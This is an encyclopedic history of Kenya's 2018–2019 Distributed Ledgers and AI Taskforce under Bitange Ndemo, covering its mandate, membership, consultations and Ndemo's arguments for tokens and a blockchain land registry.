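# Bitange Ndemo and Kenya's Distributed Ledgers and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce, 2018–2019

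## How the taskforce was set up and what it was asked to do, January to March 2018

In February 2018, Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and Technology (the ICT ministry) appointed the Distributed Ledgers and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce, also called the Blockchain and AI Taskforce, to advise the government on blockchain, artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies. The taskforce submitted its report in July 2019. Its chair was Bitange Ndemo, a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Nairobi. From 2005 to 2013, under President Mwai Kibaki, Ndemo had been Permanent Secretary, the top civil servant, in the ministry responsible for information and communications. According to CIO Africa's profile of the taskforce members, *Who made the cut to new 11 person Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence*, his priority had been to connect East Africa to the rest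 of the world by undersea fibre-optic cable, and he also helped to launch Konza, a planned technology city outside Nairobi.

### Blockchain, AI and the Big Four Agenda

Most ledgers have a single keeper that everyone else has to trust, such as a bank that records its customers' balances or a land registry that records who owns which plot. In a distributed ledger, many parties hold matching copies of the record and agree on each change through a shared procedure called a consensus protocol. A blockchain is a distributed ledger that stores its entries in blocks, each of which contains a short digital fingerprint of the block before it. If someone alters an old entry, its block no longer matches the fingerprint in the next block, and the other holders of copies can see the mismatch.

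In early 2018 the Kenyan press usually mentioned blockchain together with Bitcoin. John Walubengo, a computing lecturer and member of the taskforce, tried to broaden the discussion in his *Nation* column *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence* (2018). He argued that trust is a problem when a single authority controls a record, because the authority can abuse it and the whole system fails if the authority does. He saw this weakness in finance, lands, customs, insurance, the stock market and elections, and also in Uber, Facebook and Google.

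Some coverage exaggerated how secure a blockchain is. CoinJournal's *Kenyan government forms blockchain taskforce* said that copies on millions of computers make hacking impossible. A blockchain makes it hard to change an entry afterwards, but it cannot verify that the entry was true when someone made it, so a forged title deed entered on the first day would be as well protected as a genuine one.

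AI covers computer systems that do tasks normally thought to need human intelligence, and in 2018 they did so mostly by finding patterns in large amounts of data. Walubengo's examples in the Nation column were chess programs, self-driving cars, the map application that directs a driver to a petrol station, and a system that compares a chest X-ray with thousands of earlier ones. The X-ray system had an obvious appeal in rural areas with few radiologists. Walubengo also warned that faulty data would produce faulty and possibly fatal readings, and proposed keeping important datasets on a blockchain. This was one of the few arguments at the time that connected the taskforce's two subjects, but it only partly works, because a blockchain would protect the X-rays from tampering without correcting any that were mislabelled.

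The government took an interest because of the Big Four Agenda, President Uhuru Kenyatta's second-term priorities of food security, affordable housing, manufacturing and universal health coverage. The presidency's press release of 27 February 2018 shows how Kenyatta connected technology to these priorities. Wangari Kabiru (2018) reposted it in full to the mailing list of KICTANet, a Kenyan network for people interested in ICT policy, under the title *Technology will be major driver for Big Four plan, President Kenyatta says*. According to the release, farmers would get better weather and crop information, fairer prices and a way to track counterfeit seed and fertiliser, while patients would get better information and health workers better training. Most of these are benefits of digital technology in general. A shared, tamper-resistant record is an obvious tool only for tracking counterfeits,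 and none of the benefits depends on AI.

### From the January announcement to the gazette

The idea of a taskforce was circulating by mid-January 2018. On 17 January a KICTANet subscriber shared a link to a news report whose web address contained the phrase "blockchain artificial intelligence taskforce". A few hours later another subscriber, Rad! (2018), asked in *Government going for blockchain technology* how one could join. ITWeb's *Kenya to set up blockchain taskforce* later reported that Joe Mucheru, the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for ICT, had confirmed in January that the government intended to set up a taskforce on blockchain, and had said that the ministry already had applications from people who wanted to take part.

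Kenya's financial regulators were meanwhile telling the public to avoid cryptocurrencies, the most familiar use of the technology. In December 2015 the Central Bank of Kenya's *Caution to the Public on Virtual Currencies such as Bitcoin* (2015) had warned that criminals could use largely untraceable transactions to launder money or finance terrorism, that customers would have no legal redress if an exchange collapsed, and that no asset backed the price. It also said that nobody was licensed to transfer money in Kenya by virtual currency, and told the public to "desist from transacting in Bitcoin and similar products". In January 2018 the bank's governor, Patrick Njoroge, told reporters that cryptocurrencies were "a bubble of a kind" and that buyers should be ready to lose everything, according to The Standard's *Central Bank warns investors against Bitcoin*.

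The Capital Markets Authority, which regulates investments, followed on 21 February with a warning about initial coin offerings, in which a company creates digital tokens on a distributed ledger and sells them to investors. Capital FM (2018) reported that the authority had licensed none and that it warned of fraud and of volatile, opaque prices. Nation's *On virtual cash you are alone, warns markets authority* connected the timing to Nurucoin, a local token run by the owners of a Kenyan e-commerce platform called BlazeBay. A Kenyan blockchain venture was therefore the apparent target of a public warning a week before Mucheru named the taskforce. The central bank's notice deals only with virtual currencies, and the reports of the authority's statement concern the sale of tokens, so neither regulator was objecting to a land registry on a distributed ledger. ITWeb's article nevertheless describes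 both as wary of blockchain technology as well as cryptocurrency.

On 27 February, Kenyatta announced that the ICT ministry would set up a taskforce, speaking at a symposium on Africa's digital economy held at Strathmore University in Nairobi with the US Chamber of Commerce and Microsoft. "We cannot let these opportunities pass us by," the president said. The press release that Kabiru posted describes the taskforce's subject as blockchain and the internet of things (everyday devices and sensors that exchange data over the internet), and does not include AI. Kenyatta wanted the taskforce to study challenges as well as benefits, and mentioned cybersecurity and the skills young people would need. Much of the speech was about Kenya's place in the world. Kenyatta said that earlier industrial revolutions had passed Africa by, in remarks also quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Kenya's Government Task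 Force to Explore Blockchains for Land and Education* (2018), and did not want that to happen again.

Kenyatta cited M-Pesa, the country's mobile money service, and the companies M-Kopa, Gro Intelligence and Andela as proof that Kenya could lead. M-Pesa is an awkward precedent for blockchain because people trusted it even though one operator controls its central system. Kabiru complained that Kenyans' innovativeness had come to be measured by technologies of which they were merely good consumers.

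On 28 February, the day after the president's speech, Mucheru named Ndemo and ten others. CIO Africa remarked that the appointment "barely 24 hours later" had started a lot of conversation in a country used to a government that moved slowly. But the January exchanges show that Mucheru had announced the plan about six weeks earlier and that people had already applied. He also spoke at the Strathmore symposium. The president's speech therefore looks more like the public launch of a project the ministry already had in hand than the order that began it. The overnight change of subject from the internet of things to AI also suggests this, since the report circulating in January had already paired AI with blockchain. It is less clear when Mucheru chose the members, and he may well have done so quickly.

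Mucheru legally appointed the taskforce and stated its task through a notice in the Kenya Gazette, the government's official journal. The notice is dated 28 February and appeared in the issue of 9 March 2018 (Vol. CXX, No. 33). Digital Policy Alert, an international database of digital regulation, lists it as Gazette Notice No. 2095 in its entry *Cabinet Secretary for Information, Communication, and Technology establishes the Distributed Ledgers Technologies*.

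### Two versions of the mandate

The notice described the taskforce's job slightly differently from the minister. Its central passage, as quoted by the Kenyan radio station Baraka FM, appoints the taskforce for the "exploration and analysis" of digital technologies that could transform Kenya's economy, and names distributed ledgers (blockchain and hashgraph), AI, 5G wireless networks and the internet of things. Hashgraph is a rival design to blockchain that links records in a web instead of a single chain. The taskforce was to examine how these technologies could help the government deliver the Big Four, and to submit a progress report three months after its appointment.

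Mucheru, speaking to journalists at the launch, asked for a good deal more. The tasks that Kenyan outlets reported were these:

- Publish a roadmap for distributed ledgers and AI covering the next fifteen years, with the main aim of making Kenya a leader in job creation through the Big Four (Abacus, a Kenyan financial site).
- Recommend, within three months, how the government could use the technologies over the next five years, with further milestones in 2027 and 2032 (Abacus).
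- Review the pros and cons of blockchain and its use in government services and job creation, and draw up an implementation strategy with performance indicators and delivery dates (Citizen Digital's *Govt sets up blockchain taskforce*).
- Consider business incubation hubs outside Nairobi, and explore a savings co-operative or fund for innovation within twelve months (Biashara Leo's *Bitange Ndemo To Lead Blockchain Taskforce*).

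The two versions are compatible but would produce different documents. The notice covers more technologies and describes a study. Mucheru left 5G and the internet of things out of the headline task and asked for a plan that could be carried out and measured. Walubengo's column suggests that the members leaned towards Mucheru's version. Citing the gazette notice, Walubengo summed up the role "in a nutshell" as exploring and publishing a roadmap for blockchain and AI. When the taskforce delivered its report, Korir (2019) still described the roadmap on the ICT ministry's website as covering fifteen years.

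The accounts differ more on timing. A progress report after three months implies that work will continue, but Mucheru wanted recommendations by then, and several outlets reported that the taskforce would exist for only three months. Counted from 28 February, the three months ended in late May 2018, and the taskforce missed the deadline for recommendations by more than a year. Reports also differed on how the roadmap was divided. Abacus quoted Mucheru as describing five-year periods, "bite-sized chunks" for a field in which he said one year is worth almost five elsewhere, while Citizen Digital quoted him as describing four-year blocks. Only the five-year periods divide evenly into the roadmap's fifteen years and fit its milestones of 2027 and 2032.

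Mucheru wanted to use the technologies for financial inclusion, cybersecurity, land titles, elections, a single digital identity and public services in general. His most concrete example was land. He said at the launch that people were producing fake title deeds and that the government needed "a single source of truth" for checking claims to plots. There was also an industrial programme of semiconductor and electronics manufacturing, cloud services, and hubs for logistics and financial technology. Mucheru also wanted Kenya to rank first in online searches for terms such as "entrepreneurship" and "venture capital funds". This was a lot to ask of eleven people in three months, and very little of it concerned AI. Citizen Digital described a review of blockchain, and Mucheru's main example, the land register, was a record-keeping problem.

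The mandate also covered regulation, mostly where it was missing. "There are no laws today to do with that," the minister, Mucheru, said of blockchain, according to CoinJournal. He hoped the taskforce would offer guidance, and some businesses wanted it too. Elizabeth Rossiello, chief executive of the payments company BitPesa, told Bitcoin Magazine that clearer rules would let Kenyan start-ups use blockchain and still hold bank accounts. She welcomed the taskforce as a sign that official attitudes were softening.

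Mucheru responded to the financial regulators' warnings by saying that they had "not said it's illegal", Citizen Digital reported. He argued that Kenya could therefore neither ignore the technology nor rush to adopt it, and need not be first as long as it was not last. His claim about illegality was strictly correct, since the central bank's notice did not declare owning Bitcoin a crime. But he also said the regulators had cautioned people "not necessarily to invest", which is much milder than telling them to desist. The minister was making room for a blockchain policy alongside a warning about cryptocurrency, but he did not say how a taskforce under the ICT ministry would settle matters that belonged to the central bank.

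The taskforce was given little instruction on risk. Kenyatta had spoken of challenges and cybersecurity, Mucheru of pros and cons, and Walubengo wrote that the taskforce must identify the risks and propose ways to reduce them. Neither the passage of the notice that Baraka FM quoted nor Mucheru's remarks in these launch reports mention privacy, discrimination by automated systems, or who should answer for a wrong decision. Job creation was the main aim, but the reported tasks do not include asking which jobs automation might remove. These omissions mattered in practice because Mucheru wanted a single digital identity and new technology in elections, and Kenya in early 2018 had no general data protection law.

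*Old Cracks New Tech* (2021), an Oxford report on AI in government, described the taskforce as formed to encourage the adoption of AI and blockchain. Judging by the taskforce's launch, that description is fair. Mucheru and Kenyatta had largely decided that Kenya should use these technologies, and they wanted Ndemo to plan where and how soon.

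## Who sat on the taskforce and how it consulted, March to November 2018

Mucheru drew most of the taskforce's first members from business. CIO Africa profiled nine of the eleven and listed the field each of Ndemo's colleagues would cover, but had no details yet on John Gitau and Mahmoud Mohammed Noor.

| Member | Post in early 2018 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Bitange Ndemo (chair) | Professor of entrepreneurship, University of Nairobi | Not given |
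| Juliana Rotich | Venture partner, Africa Technology Ventures | Technology and industry |
| Stephen Chege | Director of corporate affairs, Safaricom | Legal and regulatory, scale |
| Charity Wayua | Research manager, IBM Research Africa | Research, ease of doing business |
| Elizabeth Ondula | Research software engineer, IBM Research Africa | Technology, blockchain research |
| John Walubengo | Dean of computing and IT, Multimedia University | Technology, education and industry |
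| Fred Michuki | Managing director, Mobile Financial Solutions | Global finance, scale |
| Lesley Mbogo | Head of mobile apps, M-Kopa | Technology, e-commerce |
| Michael Onyango | Project lead, AfricaCreativeHub; former ICT minister of Kisumu County | Technology, devolution, community and policy |
| John Gitau | Not given | Not given |
| Mahmoud Mohammed Noor | Not given | Not given |

None of these fields is AI, although AI was in the taskforce's name. Ondula was the only member whose fields included blockchain. At IBM she used it to protect the privacy and security of connected devices, and her skills also included machine learning. No member's field was land registration, although fake title deeds were Mucheru's main example at the launch. No member's field was health, farming or housing either, which were three of the president's four priorities.

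### Ten, eleven or fourteen members

The taskforce is usually said to have had eleven members, including Ndemo. Kenyans.co.ke's *Bitange Ndemo Selected to Lead Blockchain Taskforce* names ten others, the same ten as in the table. Abacus' *Bitange Ndemo to head task force on block chain and artificial intelligence* gives the total as ten, probably because it leaves out the chair.

The figure of fourteen comes from the ICT ministry's article on the handover of the report in July 2019, in which Korir (2019) lists thirteen members besides Ndemo. Sachin Kamath, Daniel Obam and Martin Murungi are new. Korir also lists a "Lesley Chege" but not Lesley Mbogo. All the other original members are on the list, so Chege and Mbogo are presumably the same person, either under a new surname or through a mix-up with Stephen Chege.

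It is unclear when the three joined. Kondo (2018), in *Blockchain taskforce ready with report*, still reported eleven members in November 2018, but could easily have repeated the number from the launch.

Obam was a government official. *African Perspective on the WRC-19*, an interview about the 2019 World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments agree on the use of radio frequencies, introduces Obam as Communications Secretary at Kenya's National Communications Secretariat, a state body that advises on communications policy. Obam spent more than 20 years there and specialised in regulating radio frequencies, according to CIO Africa's *Daniel Obam Joins Huawei As Special Advisor*. That expertise would have helped with 5G, one of the technologies in the gazette notice. Obam later joined Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment. Korir does not say whether Obam represented the Secretariat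 or sat as an individual expert, and gives no posts for Kamath or Murungi.

### The balance of sectors

Of the nine members CIO Africa profiled, six had their main jobs in business in early 2018 and two, Ndemo and Walubengo, worked in universities. The ninth, Onyango, had left county government for a project that connected young Africans with scholarships, jobs and funding. None of the nine was a serving official. Obam joined as the only official among the ten members whose posts are known. The other four members' posts are not known and could change this balance.

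The members had closer ties to the government than their jobs suggest. CIO Africa noted that all of them had worked with it directly or indirectly. Ndemo had run the ministry that was now asking for advice, and Walubengo consulted for the government. Wayua's team at IBM was advising it on reforms to help small businesses, work that CIO Africa credited with Kenya's rise of 21 places in the World Bank's ease of doing business ranking. The members' knowledge of how Kenyan ministries worked was useful for writing a plan that a ministry could carry out, but they were less obviously suited to asking whether the government should have distributed ledger and AI systems at all.

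*Old Cracks New Tech* reports that the announcement met "considerable scepticism and disbelief" because it followed the deeply flawed digital election of 2017, when the government had not shown it could use technology to deliver political results. Mucheru wanted the taskforce to cover elections, but none of the ten members with known posts worked for the electoral commission or an election-monitoring group.

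None of the taskforce's members worked for the central bank or the Capital Markets Authority. The membership lists do not support a later description by CoinGeek, a blockchain news site, that the taskforce included regulatory bodies and Kenyan blockchain start-ups. The central bank's absence was a practical problem, because any advice on digital money would need its agreement. The taskforce could consult the bank without giving it a seat, but a member from the bank could have raised objections while the advice was still a draft.

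Civil society had no clear representative either. Rotich came closest. She was a digital activist who had co-founded Ushahidi, a non-profit that makes tools for collecting reports from the public, but her field was technology and industry, and by 2018 her main post was in venture capital. No member is known to have held a post in a consumer group, trade union or human rights organisation. Such groups would have been the most likely to raise the questions about privacy, automated decisions and lost jobs that were missing from the launch.

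### Members' commercial ties

Two members had a formal role at Safaricom, the telecoms company that runs M-Pesa. Chege was an executive who managed its relations with ministries, parliament and regulators, including the central bank. Ndemo sat on its board. According to Safaricom (2018), he became a director on 2 March 2017 and joined the audit committee that May. He attended all five board meetings listed for 2017/18, the last on 2 March 2018, two days after Mucheru made him chair of the taskforce.

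Ndemo kept his seat on Safaricom's board throughout the taskforce's life. The Standard (2023) reported that Ory Okolloh replaced him as an independent director from 24 February 2023. Business Daily's *Safaricom replaces Bitange Ndemo in new board changes* (2023) gives the same date in its text but 2 February in a photo caption.

The directorship was public knowledge, and Ndemo's profile on the OECD's website mentions it alongside the taskforce. CIO Africa's profile does not mention it. That profile says he sat on the boards of Telkom Kenya, a rival operator, and several state bodies "by virtue of his current position", wording that seems to come from a biography written when he was Permanent Secretary.

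Safaricom had a considerable commercial interest in the taskforce's subject. It had stopped bitcoin trading platforms such as Kipochi from using M-Pesa, according to NextBillion's *Kenya is finally softening its stance on blockchain technology* (2018). A new digital currency or payment system might compete with M-Pesa or depend on access to it. The Kenyan government, which had asked for the taskforce's advice, also had a financial interest because it owned 35% of Safaricom.

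Ndemo's personal stake looks small. Safaricom paid its non-executive directors an allowance for each meeting they attended and excluded them from its other pay schemes, and its table of directors' shareholdings for March 2018 does not list him. The company also required directors to declare conflicts of interest and withdraw from related discussions, but that rule applied to decisions at Safaricom and would not have stopped a director from advising a ministry on payments.

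IBM's two members came from the same research laboratory. CIO Africa describes the mission of Wayua's team as developing "commercially viable technologies that transform how governments function", so a government that adopted blockchain or AI was a potential customer. M-Kopa and Mobile Financial Solutions also had a business interest in digital services.

It was hard to avoid giving industry seats on the taskforce. Few organisations in Kenya had run a digital system used by millions of people, and without Safaricom the taskforce would have lacked some of the most relevant experience in the country. But many of its members had an interest in the spread of digital services, and there were few members with opposing interests to test their advice. These ties are not evidence that any member favoured an employer.

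### From written proposals to hearings

Public consultation could have made up for some of this. On 5 March 2018, Walubengo told the KICTANet mailing list about a Blockchain Day at the University of Nairobi that week, which he believed was open to all (*Bitange to head Taskforce on Blockchain*, 2018). The event was a chance to learn about the technology, but the taskforce had not yet asked for evidence.

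In the same discussion, another subscriber, Mwendwa Kivuva, had already congratulated the team but warned that a land registry on a blockchain "may initially start with lies", because powerful politicians could compromise the officials who made the entries. Kivuva thought elections might have the same weakness, but did not oppose blockchain and had helped to build an application that used one to record university certificates.

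About four weeks after the launch, Walubengo wrote in his Nation column that the public could share its insights with the taskforce over the next two months, but written submissions were due much sooner, by 13 April. BitcoinKE's *Kenya Blockchain Taskforce Memoranda / Presentations close on 13th April 2018* (2018) described an invitation to outsiders who wanted to contribute ideas and "hopefully work with the taskforce" in putting them into practice. Those terms would attract people with something to offer the government as well as people with evidence or objections.

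The hearings began on Tuesday 17 April, four days after the deadline. Kenya's Ministry of ICT (2018) published a schedule for three days, each running from 8.30 am to 4 pm, and said that the taskforce would hear innovators, experts, institutions and other interested parties who had sent in presentations. The first day was at Teleposta Towers in Nairobi, where Mucheru would later receive the report. On 18 and 19 April the taskforce met at the offices of the GSMA, the international association of mobile network operators, which Chege dealt with on Safaricom's behalf. The taskforce also heard remote presentations on the last day.

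The schedule has about 60 entries, some of them repeats. Most give only a person's name, but one presenter was from Oracle, an American software company, and another from Huawei. Afrikoin Crypto and Seven Seas are listed by organisation name. Two employees of IBM, a competitor of Oracle, sat on the taskforce that was to hear Oracle's presentation.

More than twenty presenters are listed for the last day at the GSMA offices, which would have left each about twenty minutes even without breaks, and seven more presented remotely. That is enough time to describe a product or make one argument, but hardly enough for taskforce members to test a claim about security or cost.

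Anyone could make a submission, and the remote sessions helped people who could not travel to Nairobi. But the people most likely to respond within six weeks of the launch already followed the technology, and many presumably had a product or service to promote. A farmer with a disputed title deed had as much at stake in a new land registry as any software company, but was much less likely to hear of the invitation. The ministry promised to engage "with all stakeholders" on dates it would announce later.

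### How many people the taskforce heard

According to Kondo, Onyango told an audience at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology in November 2018 that there had been roughly 150 presentations, some from abroad, and that the taskforce "finally ended up having about 90 people" come to see it. Ninety is about thirty more than the number of entries on the April schedule. The taskforce may well have held later hearings, or some entries could have stood for several people from one organisation.

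It is unclear how the 150 presentations relate to the 90 people. Onyango may have meant that the taskforce received about 150 proposals and that 90 of the people who submitted them came to speak. This fits the word "finally" and the ministry's procedure, in which people sent in a presentation before appearing at a hearing. He could also have meant that 90 people gave 150 presentations between them. The totals do not show how many of the 90 worked for companies or how many spoke about AI.

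By then the members were presenting their own work. Walubengo had given the taskforce's perspective on 22 October at a session on blockchain's challenges and prospects in Kenya, according to Kabarak University's *Conference Plenary* (2018). When Onyango spoke in November, the report was ready and the taskforce had asked Mucheru for an appointment to hand it over.

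## How Ndemo explained the taskforce's purpose, March 2018 to July 2019

Ndemo began explaining the taskforce's purpose in public before it had held any hearings. The World Blockchain Summit opened at a Nairobi hotel on 22 March 2018, according to International Business Times. CIO Africa's *Dr. Ndemo* reported that he told the audience Africa had "missed two major tech waves with the internet and social media" and should not miss a third with blockchain. He blamed fear of the unknown. He expected blockchain to raise productivity in agriculture, education and manufacturing, but said the taskforce's job was to set policies, not acquire platforms.

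In BitcoinKE's interview at the same event, *A Chat with Kenya Blockchain TaskForce Chairman, Bitange Ndemo*, he welcomed the government's decision to take part in the new wave of technology instead of watching as a consumer. He also wanted people to talk less about cryptocurrency and more about farming, education and health.

### Missed waves and dependence

Ndemo told the story of the waves differently each time. In May 2018 he said Kenya had missed the internet but "caught up with mobile technology", and that blockchain was next, according to the BBC's *Why Kenya hopes blockchain can end land grabbing*. He no longer mentioned social media, and he now described the second wave as a success. In Nation's *Inside Kenya's blockchain ecosystem* (2020), published after the taskforce had reported, he said people worldwide had hesitated over the internet in the 1990s but everybody had eventually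 embraced it. If so, hesitation did little lasting harm, and there was less reason to hurry over blockchain.

At East Africa Com 2018, a telecoms and technology conference in Nairobi, Ndemo gave the reason for hurrying. "If we don't understand it we will depend on others for innovation," he said, according to ITWeb Africa's *Lack of legislation won't curb Kenya's blockchain enthusiasm* (2018).

Kenya had hardly missed out on using the internet. Ndemo had made undersea cables a priority as Permanent Secretary, and by late 2019 the national regulator put internet penetration at 112%, according to Global Voices' *Kenya now has a data protection law* (2019). A figure above 100% presumably counts subscriptions, not people, but it still indicates heavy use. Ndemo's claim is stronger if he meant that Kenya had missed out on ownership. Kenyans used Facebook, but a foreign company held their data.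 The BBC noted that Kenya had been caught up in the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British firm accused of using Facebook data without permission to target voters.

Early adoption would not necessarily have fixed this, because a country can adopt a technology early and still depend on foreign companies to supply it. Twiga Foods, a Kenyan food distributor, was planning to keep traders' credit profiles on a blockchain with IBM as its partner. To become less dependent, Kenya would have needed engineers and local suppliers, and a policy could have helped to pay for them. *Get ready with skills and local visionaries*, a Daily Nation article reposted by an Oxford commission on technology and development, described Kenya as unlikely to advance the state of the art in AI or data science. It recommended preparing workers and finding the parts of the economy where such technologies could bring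 growth. M-Pesa fits that advice quite well, since it succeeded by meeting a local need.

The comparison also rests on the assumption that blockchain belonged with the internet and mobile phones, but their success is not evidence that blockchain would succeed. Ndemo needed a separate argument that blockchain was useful, and he based it on corruption and jobs.

### Laws and sandboxes

At East Africa Com 2018, Ndemo said that Kenya's progress was limited because no sector had a full legal framework, and "if we went without the legal framework there will be problems". He proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision before full rules exist. His example was checking university certificates. He thought this would need tokens (digital units on a ledger that stand for money, an asset or a right), which the law did not fully cover.

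He also tried to reassure the banks. People had feared that blockchain and cryptocurrencies would weaken them, but he expected banks to benefit most, because a shared ledger would make transactions easier to verify. He argued that the central bank really needed a record of transactions, not "the physical resource". That argument addresses the central bank's concern about traceability but not the others in its 2015 notice, such as customers' lack of legal redress.

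A year later Ndemo put more emphasis on innovation. He spoke on Tuesday 14 May 2019, the first day of East Africa Com, which ran until 15 May according to Business France's *East Africa Com*. He said most people wanted regulation, but "regulation can't go ahead of innovation", as quoted in Kenya News Agency's *Investing in Kryptos is the way to go, Dr. Bitange Ndemo*. He now called sandboxes "the only way to move forward" in areas without rules. In 2018 he had been more cautious than Mucheru, who told the BBC that the absence of laws was an opportunity to spur innovation, but by 2019 the two men sounded much alike.

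Sandboxes suit some of Ndemo's examples better than others. A crowdfunding platform can test its service on a few willing investors, and he pointed to a Capital Markets Authority sandbox that would support this. A land registry is harder to test because someone who buys a plot during a trial needs a title that courts and banks will still recognise when the trial ends, and a neighbour with a rival claim never agreed to take part. The law would have to come first for a land registry, as Ndemo had said in 2018.

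### Paying young people in tokens

In September 2018 Ndemo told a meeting of the ICT ministry and private companies that Kenya must begin to "tokenise the economy", that is, to represent money, work and assets as tokens. The Kenyan newspaper The Star reported the speech. Two cryptocurrency news sites, CryptoGlobe and CoinGeek, relied on The Star, so they do not independently confirm its report.

The proposal was to give young people tasks and pay them in tokens that they could convert into ordinary money. Ndemo said this would reduce both unemployment and corruption. He wanted the tokens to be a digital equivalent of the shilling, which sounds close to a central bank digital currency (digital money issued by the central bank). The taskforce had suggested such a currency to the ministry in July. Ndemo now said its members were "not very enthusiastic at the moment", because people first had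 to understand how to use tokens.

Tokens do not create work by themselves. Suppose a young woman clears a drain and receives a token worth 500 shillings. When she converts it, somebody has to pay her 500 shillings. If the government pays, the scheme costs at least as much as paying her through M-Pesa, and the job exists because the government funded it. If nobody guarantees the exchange, she risks the token losing value before she needs to buy food.

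Later Kenyan projects support parts of the idea. Mercy Corps, an aid organisation, described a pilot that paid young people for online work in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against an ordinary currency. One participant, Lucy, could earn up to 800 shillings (about $7) on a productive day by tagging photos or transcribing audio. The work came from global technology firms. The tokens were a way to pay her, which can still matter when the client is abroad and bank transfers are expensive.

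Sarafu, a network of community currencies that began in a Mombasa neighbourhood, is better evidence for Ndemo. Members use its tokens to trade goods and services when shillings are short. *Photography of Silicon Savannah* reports $3 million in trade among 58,600 users, or about $51 each. Some of that trade might not have happened without the tokens, but the total doesn't distinguish it from purchases people would otherwise have made in cash. Sarafu also differs from Ndemo's plan in that its tokens are useful because neighbours accept them, not because someone exchanges them for shillings.

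Ndemo's argument about corruption depends on tracing payments. In May 2019 he said that a blockchain could show whether someone had taken money from a co-operative and for what purpose. It could show that a payment left the account, and a treasurer could not delete the entry afterwards. But it would show only the purpose the treasurer entered, and it could not trace the money after someone withdrew it as cash.

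By then he was also promoting tokens as investments. According to Kenya News Agency's report of the conference, Kenyans had spent more than 160 billion shillings (about $1.6 billion) on cryptocurrencies without understanding their use. Ndemo said most people had lost money, and advised buying a local coin tied to an identifiable organisation. He added that the taskforce had recommended a framework for digital assets, through which Kenyans could raise funds locally. His advice would not have ruled out Nurucoin, a local coin tied to an identifiable company and the apparent target of the Capital Markets Authority's warning in February 2018. Buyers can more easily sue an issuer they can identify, but its business may still be unsound.

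### A land title on a shared ledger

In July 2019, Ndemo made his most specific claim about corruption. He said in ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to deploy AI and blockchain to weed out corruption* (2019) that a blockchain-based land registry would "considerably improve the citizens' ability to prove land ...", help them get credit, and reduce corruption in the existing system. The BBC reported that fraudsters working with land officials were known to change the records, so even a title deed did not guarantee ownership. Many owners painted "This Land Is Not For Sale" on their property.

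Walubengo, Ndemo's colleague on the taskforce, later explained how such a registry might work in Nation's *Why Lands Ministry should consider blockchain solutions*. Several bodies would each keep a copy of the register on their own computers. He suggested the land commission, the Law Society of Kenya, the bankers' association and the surveyors. With the possible frauds added, a sale would run as follows:

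1. **An official enters the plot and its owner for the first time.** If the official records a school playground under a developer's name, every copy will show the developer as the owner.
2. **The owner requests a transfer from a phone or computer.** An official cannot start a sale behind the owner's back, but a thief who controls the owner's account can.
3. **Each body's computer checks the request against its copy.** It confirms that the title exists, that the seller holds it and that the buyer exists. These checks expose a forged deed that matches no entry. They also stop a second sale of the same plot, because after the first sale the seller no longer holds the title.
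4. **The transfer goes through if a majority of the computers find it valid.** One corrupt official cannot force it through, but people who control most of the computers can.
5. **Every body stores the new entry.** If someone in the lands ministry later alters the ministry's copy, the other copies expose the change.

A shared ledger would therefore work best against the fraud that the BBC described, in which someone quietly alters an existing record. But the computers in step 3 check a request only against the ledger, so they would accept a false owner entered in step 1. In a late 2017 column in the Nation, *Lands ministry should go beyond simply digitising records*, Walubengo complained that an ordinary electronic registry would let people sell land with illegally acquired deeds, but a blockchain would not prevent that either.

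Corrupt officials with authority to write to the ledger would remain a problem after the first entry too. Owners die, lose their passwords or lose court cases, and somebody must then be able to move a title without the recorded owner's consent. In *On the Dangers of Cryptocurrencies and the Uselessness of Blockchain*, the security expert Bruce Schneier summarised the cryptographer Matthew Green's answer that a permanent ledger can have a system of governance on top that allows reversals. That would work, but whoever held the power of reversal would be a target for bribes, although each use of the power would leave a visible entry.

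For the general objection to Ndemo's argument, the BBC quoted Kai Stinchcombe, the founder of an American financial company. Stinchcombe accepted that data on a blockchain is hard to tamper with, but denied that a blockchain is a good way to create data with integrity. In the full essay, published by FinTech Futures as *blockchain is not only crappy technology but a bad vision*, he added that if only trusted organisations may make entries, the result is much like an ordinary ledger.

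The best reply is in Walubengo's design, which would let Kenya divide trust among bodies with different interests instead of trusting nobody or relying on the lands ministry alone. A bank that lends against land, for example, has good reason to reject a doubtful transfer. Walubengo also conceded that the first entry "must be of the highest integrity". Dividing trust answers Stinchcombe on later tampering and on single corrupt insiders, though the bodies would have to make real enquiries, because computers that run the same automatic checks will all approve the same well-prepared fraud. It also narrows the case for blockchain in particular, because if the benefit comes from independent bodies holding copies, an ordinary database that sends them signed copies of every change would provide much of it.

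Making the first entry would have been a very large task in Kenya. Communities hold about two thirds of the country's land by custom, without formal title deeds, according to *Blockchain could revolutionise African land ownership*, an article in Zimbabwe's *The Herald*. Before any of that land could go on a ledger, someone would have to decide who owned it and where the boundaries ran. The lands ministry had digitised only a third of its 57 paper registries when the article was written.

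Georgia added a blockchain to its land registry in 2016. Per Aarvik's *Anti-corruption reforms have been successful in Georgia* (U4, 2022) found that most of the improvement came earlier. From 2004 the government had replaced the old registries, simplified registration, digitised maps and records, and replaced bribes for faster service with official fees. The country's score on an international index of perceived corruption rose after these reforms and flattened after 2016. That index covers the whole state, so it cannot show that the blockchain achieved nothing, and a registry that was already fairly clean had less room to improve. But Georgia's experience gives little support to the hope that a blockchain could replace the earlier reforms.

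Ndemo also overstated Kenya's progress. In the March 2018 interview he said that the lands ministry and the National Transport and Safety Authority had already started implementing blockchain. A year later Jerome Ochieng, the ICT ministry's Principal Secretary, said only that plans were under way for the lands ministry "to consider" a blockchain registry, according to CIO Africa's *Is achieving Kenya’s ‘Big 4’ agenda a job for emerging technologies?*. The transport projects that ITWeb Africa described in 2018 were identification stickers for cars and camera-readable number plates, neither of which needs a blockchain.

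### AI, jobs and privacy

Ndemo said much less about AI than about blockchain. The accounts of his speeches at the World Blockchain Summit, at East Africa Com 2018 and on tokens contain no argument about AI. A profile from his time as chair, *Bitange Ndemo*, lists positions on an OECD expert panel on blockchain and the World Economic Forum's Global Blockchain Council, but none on a body devoted to AI. He was also writing two newspaper columns a week, so the speeches are only part of what he told the public.

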